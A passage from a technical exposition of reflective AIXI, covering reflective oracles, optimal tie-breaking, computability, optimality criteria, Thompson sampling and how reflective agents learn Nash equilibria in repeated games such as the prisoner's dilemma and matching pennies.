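The agent's belief is a weighted mixture of all environments in the reflective class, and only percepts change the weights. Suppose there are two environments, A and B, with equal weights. In A, moving left gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and moving right does so with probability 0.2. In B, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. Otherwise, the reward is 0. The agent moves left and receives a reward of 1.

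The move leaves the weights equal, since neither environment assigns it a probability. The reward multiplies A's weight by 0.9 and B's by 0.3, so after rescaling they are 0.75 and 0.25. Under the mixture, the probability of a reward of 1 is now 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.3 = 0.75 after another move left, and 0.75 · 0.2 + 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.35 after a move right.

The program Q that yields the reflective predictor has a counterpart that outputs percepts. Its completion, again written ξᴼ, is itself an environment in the reflective class, and it dominates the class:

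ξᴼ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

The proof is the same as for bits. The inequality holds with the same fraction w(ν) for every sequence of actions, so it holds whatever policy the agent follows.

### Estimating the value of an action

AIXI's formula for the best achievable value carries over, with ξᴼ as the mixture. For the action a after the history h, it gives

V(ha) = Σₑ ξᴼ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ)·r + γ · max V(haea′)],

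where the maximum is over the next action a′. Leike and colleagues prove that a program with access to the oracle can compute this number to any precision asked for in advance. It has to control two errors.

The first comes from stopping the look-ahead after m steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the ignored ones add at least 0 to the value and at most

(1 − γ) · (γ^m + γ^(m+1) + …) = γ^m.

With γ = 0.9, looking 44 steps ahead leaves an error below 0.01, and 66 steps leave one below 0.001.

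The second error comes from the forecasts, which the program finds by binary search with the oracle. Suppose there are two possible percepts and each forecast is accurate to within a millionth. An average of two numbers between 0 and 1 then shifts by at most a millionth, and taking a maximum adds no error. Later errors count for less because of the discount, so the errors from all steps add up to at most 1/(1 − γ) millionths, which is ten millionths when γ = 0.9.

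Other ways of discounting also work, provided the program can estimate the total weight of all rewards after a given step. Wyeth and colleagues point out that estimating each step's weight separately is not enough, because a program could keep adding these weights without determining how much weight remained. A constant γ meets the requirement, as does a fixed lifetime after which rewards stop counting.

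Ordinary AIXI has no such estimate of its values, because its forecasts are only limit-computable.

### Why estimates cannot settle a tie

If two actions differ in value, the agent can now find the better one by estimating both values accurately enough. Suppose actions α and β have values 0.6 and 0.5. With estimates accurate to within 0.04, the range for α could extend down to 0.52 and the range for β up to 0.58, so the ranges may overlap and the program may need more accurate estimates. At an accuracy of 0.02, the ranges cannot overlap, and the program can stop.

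If both values are 0.5, the ranges overlap at every level of accuracy. The program cannot determine that the values are equal, because they might still differ by less than its current error. A program that stops only once it has found the better action therefore runs forever.

The reflective oracle lets the agent choose an optimal action instead of settling for an ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose value is always within ε of the best. The agent could get an ε-optimal policy by estimating each action's value only to a fixed accuracy and taking whichever action looks better, but it can then choose the worse action whenever the difference is small.

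### One query about the difference

Leike and colleagues define a program T that, after the history h, outputs a 1 with probability

(V(hα) − V(hβ) + 1) / 2

and a 0 otherwise. Both values lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1, and the formula always gives a valid probability. It exceeds 1/2 exactly when α is better.

T can estimate this probability to any precision, so it can sample from it by picking a random point between 0 and 1, as Q does. T halts with probability 1, so the oracle has no missing probability to assign.

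The agent queries the oracle about T at the threshold 1/2 instead of running T. It takes α if the answer is 1 and β if the answer is 0.

| V(hα) | V(hβ) | Probability that T outputs 1 | Oracle's answer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | α |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0 | β |
| 0.500002 | 0.5 | 0.500001 | 1 | α |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 or 1, possibly at random | α or β |

In the first row, running T and following its output would select the worse action 45 per cent of the time. Querying the oracle selects α every time, because a reflective oracle must answer 1 with certainty whenever the probability is above the threshold. In a tie the oracle may randomise, but then both actions are optimal. When several agents interact, the probabilities of these random answers matter a great deal.

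The agent can act optimally using the query, but not using estimation, because the query doesn't require it to find out whether α and β are tied. If the answer is 1, α is at least as good as β, so the agent can take α. If the answer is 0, β is at least as good as α, so the agent can take β.

When there are more than two actions, Wyeth and colleagues have the agent compare them in pairs. The agent compares the first action with the second, keeps the winner, compares that with the third, and so on, so four actions take three oracle queries. If the values are 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, the second action beats the first, the oracle picks either the second or the third, which are tied, and the winner beats the fourth.

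The order of comparison can affect how often the agent takes each of several equally good actions, but it doesn't affect the value. If three actions tie and the oracle answers each query with a fair coin, the agent takes the third action half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time.

### An agent that its environments can contain

The 2015 paper on reflective AIXI stated without proof that an optimal policy of this kind exists. Leike and colleagues proved it in 2016 for every environment in the reflective class. The mixture ξᴼ is in that class, so the theorem also applies to it, and the resulting policy is reflective AIXI.

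Reflective AIXI is therefore a program with access to the same oracle that its hypotheses use. Its policy belongs to the reflective class of policies, so the reflective class of environments includes games of matching pennies against reflective AIXI. It also includes games against opponents with other priors or discount factors, as long as programs can estimate those priors and discount factors.

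Like the program Q, each agent queries the oracle about programs instead of running them, so two such agents do not simulate each other endlessly.

### Why the policy has to be random

Every environment also has a deterministic optimal policy, such as the one that takes the best action and chooses α in a tie. Leike and colleagues remark that such policies are typically outside the reflective class. A program that follows this rule would have to recognise ties, which it cannot do with a reflective oracle.

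No deterministic policy avoids this problem for the mixture ξᴼ. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no ordinary program computes AIXI's policy, and its argument carries over to programs with a reflective oracle as follows.

1. Suppose a deterministic policy π is optimal for ξᴼ and belongs to the reflective class. Then the class also contains an environment μ that works out what π would do at each step. It pays 0 as long as the agent does the same, and 1 forever from the first time the agent does anything else.
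2. An agent that follows π in μ receives only zeros. Its forecasts along its own path converge to the truth, so the value it expects from following π falls toward 0.
3. Because μ predicted every one of these zeros with certainty, its weight in the mixture never falls below its prior weight w. Doing something else would bring a reward of 1 forever in μ, so it has an expected value of at least w.
4. Once the value of following π falls below w, the agent would do better to deviate. So π is not optimal after all.

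Reflective AIXI's own policy is optimal for ξᴼ and belongs to the class, so it must randomise after some histories. This randomisation avoids the contradiction because the environment's call to the agent's program and the agent's actual choice use separate random answers, so the two can differ in a tie.

In simple environments, a deterministic policy may well be in the class. If α always gives a reward of 1 and β always gives a reward of 0, "always α" is optimal, and an ordinary program can carry it out.

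### How hard the two agents are to compute

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, because ordinary programs can't approximate anything harder to compute. They conclude that AIXI is not limit-computable.

One reason is that two actions, α and β, can have equal values. Suppose a program produces successive guesses at these values. The guesses may put α slightly ahead, then β, and keep switching forever, so the program never settles on a better action even though its guesses at the values converge.

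The other reason is that environments may stop producing percepts. The original definition of AIXI with an unlimited horizon only counts rewards in futures that never end. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. Under this definition the agent chooses β. To evaluate an action, it has to determine which futures go on forever, and because of this, even an ε-optimal version of the agent is not limit-computable for some universal machines.

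Leike and Hutter therefore recommend a recursive definition of value, which counts every reward received, even if the environment later ends. The value and an ε-optimal policy are then both limit-computable. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018), the journal version of this work, also presents both the negative result for AIXI and limit-computable approximations that are ε-optimal.

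Leike and Hutter show that the exactly optimal policy under the recursive definition is at most one level harder than limit-computable, meaning that a program with a halting oracle could produce guesses that converge to it. They also prove that no ordinary program computes this policy, but they don't prove that it isn't limit-computable. The claim that AIXI is not limit-computable therefore depends on the original definition.

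| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition | not limit-computable for some universal machines | not limit-computable for some universal machines |
| AIXI, recursive definition | at most one level above limit-computable | limit-computable |
| Reflective AIXI with a limit-computable oracle | limit-computable | limit-computable |

Reflective AIXI avoids both obstacles. Completion gives every environment a next percept after every history, so no future ends early and the two definitions of value agree. When there are two actions, the agent takes α with the same probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query about T. If the oracle is limit-computable, a program's guesses at this probability converge even when the actions tie, for example to 0.4, whereas guesses at a single winning action may never converge.

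How much this improves on AIXI is debatable. The ε in the recursive version can shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate, so Leike and Hutter do not consider it a serious restriction. The larger difference is that an ε-optimal AIXI still has no hypotheses for agents like itself.

### What the approximation offers

A limit-computable agent has an anytime algorithm, a procedure that one can stop at any moment to get a provisional answer. For reflective AIXI, this procedure has to approximate the oracle. Leike and colleagues' version lists all possible queries and builds a table of answers in stages.

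At stage k, the table contains an answer probability for each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). The procedure runs the programs in those queries for at most k steps, using the table in place of the oracle. A run that takes longer, or that makes a query not yet in the table, counts as having no output. The procedure then checks whether the table satisfies the two conditions for a reflective oracle, as far as these short runs can show.

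If the table passes, the procedure adds the next query and refines the earlier answers slightly. If no refinement passes, it goes back and revises an earlier stage. Going from nine to ten queries can require trying about 20 million tables.

A reflective oracle exists, and its rounded answers pass every check, so the search always has a candidate left. Each stage has finitely many candidates, so the procedure revises it only finitely often. Every answer converges, and the limits form a reflective oracle. To act, one stops the procedure and draws an action using the current answers.

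A contradiction that appears at stage one million may force a change at stage ten, so even a long period without revisions does not show that the procedure's answers are good. The agent has no answer to use until the list reaches the query about T. Two agents that stop their procedures at different times may also act on tables that disagree, although the theory assumes that they share one oracle.

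Wyeth and Hutter nevertheless call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Their main reason is this anytime algorithm, a better computability result than any demonstrated for exact AIXI. They think it even suggests an effective way to approximate AIXI.

The serious limitation, according to Wyeth and Hutter, is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computation. A real agent might gain from rewriting its program to run faster, but the definition of reflective AIXI ignores running time. They therefore leave open how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly makes itself more capable.

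## Which of AIXI's optimality properties carry over

Reflective AIXI takes the best action according to its own beliefs, but that action may be poor in its actual environment. Theorists have proposed several standards for judging AIXI, and in the single-agent setting, reflective AIXI meets and fails the same ones as AIXI. The positive results follow from how the two agents choose actions and from the dominance property of their mixtures. The negative results use simple, computable environments, all of which belong to the reflective class.

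### Optimality under the agent's own prior

A policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior if no other policy has a higher value under the mixture defined by that prior. AIXI and reflective AIXI are Bayes-optimal because each always takes an action with the highest value under its own mixture.

The value of a policy under a mixture is the weighted average of its values in each environment. Suppose two environments have equal weight. A cautious policy has value 0.6 in both, and a bold one has value 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The averages are 0.6 and 0.55, so a Bayes-optimal agent starts out cautiously even if it is in the first environment.

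If the prior weights sum to less than 1, the oracle fills in the missing probability, which in effect adds one more environment with the missing weight. Reflective AIXI is Bayes-optimal for the prior that includes this environment.

### Learning the value of its own policy

Leike and colleagues state a lemma called on-policy value convergence for the reflective class. Write V(π, ν, h) for the value of the policy π in the environment ν after the history h. For every policy π and every environment μ in the class,

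V(π, ξᴼ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

with probability 1 as h grows, provided that π chooses the actions and μ produces the percepts. The proof in Leike's thesis has three steps.

1. With π fixed, the probability of a history is the product of its action probabilities and its percept probabilities. The action probabilities are the same under ξᴼ and μ, so ξᴼ gives every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it.
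2. By the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the probabilities that ξᴼ and μ assign to future events therefore come together, for all events at once.
3. A value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1. If two probability measures differ by at most 0.01 on every event, the two averages differ by at most 0.01.

An agent that keeps expecting a value of 0.7 from its own policy is therefore right in the long run. AIXI has the same guarantee for environments in its class, but that class does not include a world with a second AIXI. The reflective version of the lemma also covers worlds that contain other reflective agents.

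The lemma does not cover actions that the agent never tries. Another policy may have a much higher value in μ, but if the agent underestimates that value, it may never follow the policy and so never discover the mistake.

### A better action that the agent never tries

Suppose an agent can take a safe action or a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 each time. Taking the risky action once fixes all later rewards at 1 in one environment, "heaven", and at 0 in the other, "hell". The agent's prior assigns probability p to hell and 1 − p to heaven.

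The risky action has an expected value of 1 − p, and the safe one has a value of 0.5. If p is 0.6, the risky action is worth 0.4, so the agent takes the safe one and receives a reward of 0.5. Both environments give this reward with certainty, so p is still 0.6 at the next step, and the agent makes the same choice. Whenever p is above 1/2, the agent never tries the risky action, and no evidence it gathers changes p.

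If the agent is actually in heaven, the best achievable value is 1, but the agent's value stays at 0.5. Its policy is therefore not asymptotically optimal, since that would require its value to approach the best achievable value in every environment of the class. On-policy value convergence still holds, because the agent expects 0.5 and receives 0.5.

A prior with p below 1/2 would avoid this failure, but no prior avoids all such failures. Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in any class that contains the computable environments. The proof, as Leike presents it, uses an environment μ in which staying gives a reward of 0.5 and exploring starts a long detour without reward. A detour that starts at step t lasts so long that the rewards after it make up at most 1/t of the discounted total.

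1. Suppose the agent keeps exploring forever. At the start of each late detour its value is close to 0, and by on-policy value convergence the value it expects is close to 0 too.
2. Because μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, its weight never falls below its prior weight w. Staying is worth 0.5 in μ, so the agent can always expect at least 0.5w by staying.
3. These two statements contradict each other, so at some point the agent stops exploring for good.
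4. Another environment behaves exactly like μ up to that point, and afterwards pays 1 forever to an agent that explores. In this environment the agent goes on staying, and its value remains 0.5 below the best achievable value.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The theorem applies to reflective AIXI because, as Wyeth and colleagues show, the reflective class contains every estimable environment. Reflective AIXI may randomise when actions tie, so it may stop exploring at different times in different runs. But we can choose an environment that changes so late that the agent has already stopped exploring in 99 per cent of runs.

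Bayesian agents do better in some narrower classes of environments, such as ergodic Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and in which the agent can always reach every state. Hutter proved that an agent whose mixture contains only such environments is asymptotically optimal in them if it looks further and further ahead over time.

### Dogmatic priors

The prior can do more harm than discourage one risky action. Leike and Hutter's paper on bad universal priors shows that for any computable policy π, some prior, which they call dogmatic, makes AIXI follow π as long as π's expected value under that prior stays above a tiny value ε.

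In Leike's version of the construction, every environment ν gets a dogmatic copy. The copy behaves like ν while the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new prior assigns total weight 1 − ε to the copies and ε to the original environments.

Let π be "always go left", let its value be 0.3, and let ε be 0.01. Going right has a value of 0 in all the copies and at most 1 in the originals, so its expected value is at most 0.01 and the agent goes left. An original and its copy predict the same percepts as long as the agent goes left, so the total weight of the copies stays at 0.99. The agent would go right only if the expected value of going left fell to about 0.01, even if going right gives a reward of 1 at every step.

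In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, π could be a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior then does worse than random guessing.

The argument carries over to the reflective class because the class contains every copy. The program for a copy checks whether the agent's past actions match π. If they do, it uses the oracle to draw the next percept from the completion of ν. Otherwise, it outputs a reward of 0. Leike and colleagues apply dogmatic priors to reflective agents directly.

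Dogmatic priors also show why changing the universal machine matters far more for an agent than for a predictor. With ε = 1/1024, the new prior divides the weight of every original environment by 1,024, which is equivalent to adding 10 bits to its description. This adds at most 7 to the bound on a predictor's total error, but it can make an agent follow π forever.

Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior, for agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, and a coin is flipped in advance for each step. If the coin for a step shows heads, the environment swaps the two actions at that step. An agent that doesn't know the coin flips sees no difference between its actions at any step, so every policy is optimal. This argument also carries over to reflective AIXI if the weights sum to 1. Reflective AIXI then faces an exact tie at every step, and the reflective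 oracle may answer each comparison in any way, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the oracle.

Leike's third example, the Gödel prior, does not carry over, because reflective AIXI does not search for proofs. The prior disables AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI that follows a policy only if it has proved a lower bound on the policy's value, by preventing it from finding any such proof.

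Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the universal machines behind these priors are unnatural. A natural machine might not produce such priors, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define one by how easily universal machines simulate each other, and found that the probability distribution this approach required does not exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines that a given reference machine can simulate with a short program, but the choice of reference machine is also arbitrary.

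### Pareto optimality

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property does not depend on the prior. But Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy, including one that always takes the same action, is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments.

To see why, take any policy π and any rival that does better than π in some environment. The two policies must differ somewhere, so take one of the shortest histories after which their action probabilities differ. Suppose π then goes left with probability 0.7 and the rival with probability 0.4. Now consider an environment that produces the percepts of this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is left and 0 forever otherwise. From that point on, the expected value is 0.7 for π and 0.4 for the rival.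 The policies agree up to that point, so π does better than the rival in this environment.

This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. It therefore belongs to the reflective class, so every policy is Pareto-optimal in that class too. Leike and Hutter proved the result for deterministic policies. Leike's thesis extends it to random policies, and reflective AIXI needs this extension because its policy has to randomise after some histories.

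### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its performance in all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. With discounted rewards, the score of a policy π is

Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν in the class,

where V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν at the start. This sum equals the value of π under the mixture with weights w, so a policy has the maximal score exactly when it has the highest possible value under that mixture. AIXI has the maximal score if its prior uses the same weights as the test. So does reflective AIXI on the corresponding test for the reflective class, if the weights sum to 1.

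The score depends heavily on the weights, and therefore on the universal machine. Suppose the test puts a weight of 0.999 on an environment in which going left at the first step earns a reward of 1 forever and any other first action earns 0 forever. Then every policy that starts by going left scores at least 0.999, and every other policy scores at most 0.001, no matter how well they perform in the other environments.

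Leike and Hutter prove that, on any such test, AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also prove that for any computable policy, even "do nothing", there is a test on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Both results use dogmatic priors, so they also hold for the reflective class.

A third result carries over only in part. Any deterministic AIXI scores almost 0 on some test where other policies score almost 1. The test puts nearly all its weight on an environment that gives reward only if the first action differs from AIXI's. If two first actions tie and reflective AIXI takes each half the time, an environment that withholds reward after one of them lowers its score only to about 1/2.

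Discounting creates another problem for the measure. With γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps contribute less than 0.01 to the score. An ordinary program could look up reflective AIXI's action probabilities for the first 44 steps in a table, do nothing after that, and still score within about 0.01 of reflective AIXI.

The reflective score also depends on the choice of oracle. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since its remaining optimality properties are either trivial or dependent on the universal machine. Their conclusion also applies to reflective AIXI.

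### Thompson sampling

Asymptotic optimality is harder to dismiss than these other standards, because it does not refer to a prior and not every policy has it. An agent needs enough exploration to achieve it. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments of unknown quality, explores by acting on randomly drawn hypotheses. In Leike's version, the agent repeats two steps:

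1. Draw an environment from the posterior.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for an effective horizon, which is the number of steps after which only a fraction ε of the discounted weight remains. Then draw again.

The agent decreases ε toward zero over time. It has to explore for the whole horizon because a reward may lie at the end of a long path, and an agent that keeps turning back halfway would never find it.

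In the example with heaven and hell, let p be 0.6 again. On each draw, a Thompson sampler draws heaven with probability 0.4, and if it does, it takes the risky action. The chance that it has not tried this action after ten draws is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent.

Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, so the result applies to the reflective class. This means that for every environment in the class, the expected difference between the best achievable value and the agent's value goes to zero.

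The idea behind it is easiest to see for deterministic environments. If the agent draws an environment that predicts higher rewards than the true one can give, the actual rewards fall short and that environment loses weight. An environment whose predicted rewards are too low may survive while the agent follows its policy, because that policy may never lead to the higher rewards. But the true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent sometimes draws it, or another environment whose optimal policy does well in the true one. The rewards then exceed the low predictions. This argument is hard to complete for random environments, where a low reward may be due to chance, and Leike's proof instead measures how much the environments' predictions differ.

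Convergence in mean allows infinitely many mistakes, as long as their probability goes to zero. In Leike's example, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 and a detour gives none, but in some other environments a reward appears at the end of the detour after step k. No evidence before step k can rule out such an environment, so the agent keeps making detours forever, but less and less often. Each time, turning back after the first step would increase its value by at least (γ − γ²)/2 (0.045 for γ = 0.9). The agent's value therefore does not converge to the best achievable value with probability 1.

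### The cost of exploring everything

An agent can fall into a trap and still be asymptotically optimal. If the Thompson sampler takes the risky action and is in hell, it receives 0 forever. Every action is then equally good, so from then on its value equals the best achievable value, and it counts as optimal. Reflective AIXI would have kept its 0.5. In a class with traps, an agent must either risk getting caught or give up asymptotic optimality. Leike credits this formulation to the philosopher Toby Ord.

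Thompson sampling can also be wasteful when there are no traps. Suppose an agent can choose among 101 levers. The first gives a reward of 0.99, one of the other 100 gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 steps, an agent that always pulls the first lever gets 1 less total reward than an agent that always pulls the best one. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 worthless levers on average before it finds the best one, even if it draws a new hypothesis at every step, so it gets about 50 less.

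We can reduce this waste by giving most of the prior weight to the mixture itself, which is possible because the mixture belongs to the class. If its weight is 0.9, it stays at 0.9 after every history. The agent then follows the Bayes-optimal policy after nine draws in ten but still explores often enough for Leike's theorem to apply.

An agent's regret is the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. Ideally, regret grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. No agent can guarantee this in every environment. Suppose that in one environment going left gives reward 1 forever and going right gives reward 0 forever, and that the reverse holds in another. Whichever way the agent goes first, it loses 1 per step forever in one of the two. Leike proves that, under mild conditions on the discounting, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean does have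 regret that grows more slowly than time in recoverable environments, where an agent can make up for almost all of its earlier mistakes.

Asymptotic optimality also doesn't limit how long an agent can take to approach optimal behavior. An agent could waste its first million steps and still satisfy the definition, even though discounting makes those steps the most important. Leike therefore considers the right standard of optimality for general agents an open question.

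### The condition on the prior

Leike's theorem assumes that the agent can draw an environment from its posterior. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this can fail with the usual weights 2^(−K), which sum to less than 1. If a draw produces no environment, the definition of Thompson sampling does not specify what the agent should do.

Completion solves the corresponding problem for reflective AIXI, which only needs forecasts from a dominant mixture, but a Thompson sampler needs the weights themselves. Wyeth and colleagues consider completing each weight separately, but it is unclear whether the results would sum to 1. Dividing the weights by their sum does not work, because a program's estimates of the resulting weights could fall as well as rise.

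They therefore require a prior that is estimable and normalised, meaning that its weights sum to 1, and prove that with such a prior the Thompson sampling policy belongs to the reflective class. So the missing weight that Leike and colleagues called unimportant matters for the sampler, though not for the mixture. The condition does not weaken the optimality theorem and is easy to meet, for example with weights that halve with each additional bit of program length.

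The proof also has to work without memory of past draws, because a policy in the reflective class is a program that receives the history and outputs one action. Wyeth and colleagues have the policy use its own past actions to calculate the probability that it drew each environment. Suppose environments A and B had equal weight at the last draw. The optimal policy for A goes left, and the one for B goes left or right with equal probability because the two actions are tied. If the agent has since gone left once, the probability that it drew A is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. So at the next step it follows A's policy with probability 2/3 and B's with probability 1/3, which gives the same action probabilities as remembering the draw.

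The Thompson sampler belongs to the reflective class, so other agents can include it among their hypotheses. The results on convergence to equilibrium among several agents require this. The table compares the sampler with the two Bayes-optimal agents.

| Property | AIXI | Reflective AIXI | Thompson sampling over the reflective class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal under its own prior | yes | yes | not in general |
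| On-policy value convergence | yes, for environments in AIXI's class | yes, including worlds with other reflective agents | yes, including worlds with other reflective agents |
| Pareto-optimal | yes, like every policy | yes, like every policy | yes, like every policy |
| Maximal Legg–Hutter score | if the test uses its own prior | if the test uses its own prior and the weights sum to 1 | not in general |
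| Asymptotically optimal | no | no | in mean |
| Regret grows more slowly than time | not in general | not in general | in recoverable environments, with suitable discounting |
| Its environments can contain its own policy | no | yes | yes, with a normalised, estimable prior |

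## Reflective agents learning to play against each other

When two agents play against each other, each one's best policy depends on the other's policy, which depends on what the other expects. Game theorists often assume that the players are already in a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, instead studied how players could reach one by learning.

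The players repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own rewards, sees everyone's past actions, and starts with a prior over the other players' policies. They update this prior as they see more actions and always choose a best response to their current beliefs. If the priors are compatible with what the players actually do, the players' predictions become accurate, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. It is enough for each prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning that it assigns positive probability to the other players' actual policies.

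The theorem does not provide a way to find such priors. Each player's policy is a best response to a prior over some class of policies, so we need a class that contains the best responses to priors over that same class. Finding a large class of this kind is the grain of truth problem. A class that contains only the policies of one Nash equilibrium qualifies, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all policies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each policy positive weight.

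### A small class that works

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Leike uses these rewards for the agent whose action is on the left:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.75 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 0.25 |

Suppose the agents repeat this game forever, and the class contains only trigger policies. A trigger policy cooperates until some fixed step or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One trigger policy has no fixed step, so it never defects first.

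An opponent with a trigger policy defects forever after any defection, so the agent should then do the same. Before any defection, the agent only has to decide when to start defecting. Its best response is therefore a trigger policy too, whatever its prior. For example, let γ be 0.9 and suppose the agent is sure that its opponent will start defecting at step 10. The agent should start at step 9, which earns it an extra 0.25 at that step. If it started at step 8, it would earn an extra 0.25 at that step but 0.75 less at step 9.

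Two agents with priors over this class end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

Tit-for-tat is a policy that cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous action. Leike points out that adding it to the class breaks the grain of truth property, because a best response may now lie outside the class. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.7 to the trigger policy that starts defecting at step 10, and 0.3 to tit-for-tat. With γ = 0.9, its best response is to cooperate up to step 9 and defect at step 10. If the opponent also defects at step 10, the agent keeps defecting. If the opponent cooperates, it must be playing tit-for-tat and will defect at step 11. The agent then cooperates from step 11 onward, so both cooperate from step 12. This policy is neither a trigger policy nor tit-for-tat. If we added it to the class, new best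 responses might be missing.

According to Wyeth and colleagues, the first non-trivial class with a grain of truth took 22 years to find, and reflective oracles made finding it possible.

### Why the reflective class contains its own best responses

The reflective class of policies contains every computable policy, including tit-for-tat and all the trigger policies. Wyeth and colleagues show in three steps that it also contains the best responses to a prior over the whole class.

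1. The class has a dominant member, ζ, built in the same way as the reflective predictor but with actions as outputs. Each agent uses ζ as its belief about each opponent.
2. The rules of a computable game, combined with opponents who follow ζ, form an environment. A program with access to the oracle can compute this environment's probabilities to any precision.
3. The agent can therefore act optimally in this environment by querying the oracle about which action is better. The resulting policy is a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class.

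Because ζ dominates the class, each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, even if the opponent is an equally powerful agent with a different prior. ζ already includes the best responses to itself, so we never have to add a missing policy and recompute the mixture.

### Agents that know each other's programs

Agents that already know each other's policies have nothing to learn, but each policy still has to be a best response to the others. Leike proves that such policies exist in the reflective class for every game that a program with access to the oracle can run. The recursion theorem lets each agent's program contain the text of all the agents' programs. The program uses these texts to describe its environment and queries the oracle to find out which action is better there. With a limit-computable oracle, the policies are limit-computable too.

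In matching pennies, one agent (the matcher) wins when the coins match, and the other (the mismatcher) wins when they differ. If the mismatcher showed heads with probability above 1/2, the matcher would always show heads. The mismatcher would then always show tails, which contradicts the assumption. A probability below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so the mismatcher must show heads with probability exactly 1/2, and by the same reasoning so must the matcher. Both agents face a tie between heads and tails, and the oracle has to answer their queries with equal probabilities.

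These policies are best responses after every possible history, including histories that the agents never produce. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium.

### Learning in a known game

Suppose the agents know the rules of a repeated game but not each other's policies. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to agents that use ζ as their belief about each opponent. For every ε, with probability 1 there is a time after which the agents' policies give nearly the same probabilities to what happens next as the policies of some ε-Nash equilibrium.

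Each agent plays a best response to its forecasts. Dominance makes these forecasts become accurate, but only for histories that occur. Suppose two agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because each expects the other to punish a single defection forever. If one would in fact forgive it, the other could gain by defecting once, so the other's policy is not a best response to its opponent's actual policy. But it never finds out. Still, two trigger policies that do punish forever would produce the same actions, and they are in equilibrium.

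In 2016, Leike and colleagues made a stronger claim, that each agent's policy eventually becomes an ε-best response, meaning that no other policy would improve on it by more than ε. They also thought that each agent had to know that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues prove the weaker claim about play and show that the agents do not need to know this.

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents approach. *Belief Learning*, a survey of this branch of game theory, explains that they approach an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, which usually has very many equilibria when the players are patient. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, the agents may end up defecting forever.

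### How the agents come to play 50–50

Repeated matching pennies has a unique equilibrium, in which both agents show heads with probability 1/2 at every step. An ε-Nash equilibrium allows some deviation from these probabilities. Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability 1/2 + d at the current step.

- The mismatcher could show tails now and play 50–50 afterwards, for a value of 1/2 + (1 − γ)d. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, its actual value is at most ε below this.
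- The matcher could guarantee itself 1/2 by playing 50–50, so its actual value is at least 1/2 − ε. If both agents have the same γ, their values add up to 1, so the mismatcher's value is at most 1/2 + ε.

Together, these give d ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the matcher shows heads at most about 52 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.99, the current step counts for so little that the same ε allows any d. Wyeth and colleagues state the 50–50 result for γ close to 0, where it is clearest. Because the theorem holds for every ε, d still goes to zero for any fixed γ below 1, but this may take much longer when γ is close to 1.

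Wyeth and colleagues note that in rock, paper, scissors, a Bayesian player who has seen an opponent mostly choose rock might choose paper. Reflective agents exploit predictable opponents in the same way and randomise only when two actions have exactly the same value.

A simplified example shows how such exact ties arise. Suppose both agents care only about the current round. The matcher gives the mismatcher's actual policy a weight of 0.5, and its other hypotheses together forecast heads with probability 0.6. The mismatcher gives the matcher's actual policy a weight of 0.5, and its other hypotheses forecast heads with probability 0.3. Let p be the probability that the matcher shows heads, and q the probability that the mismatcher does. Their forecasts of each other are then

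matcher's forecast: 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5q = 0.3 + 0.5q,

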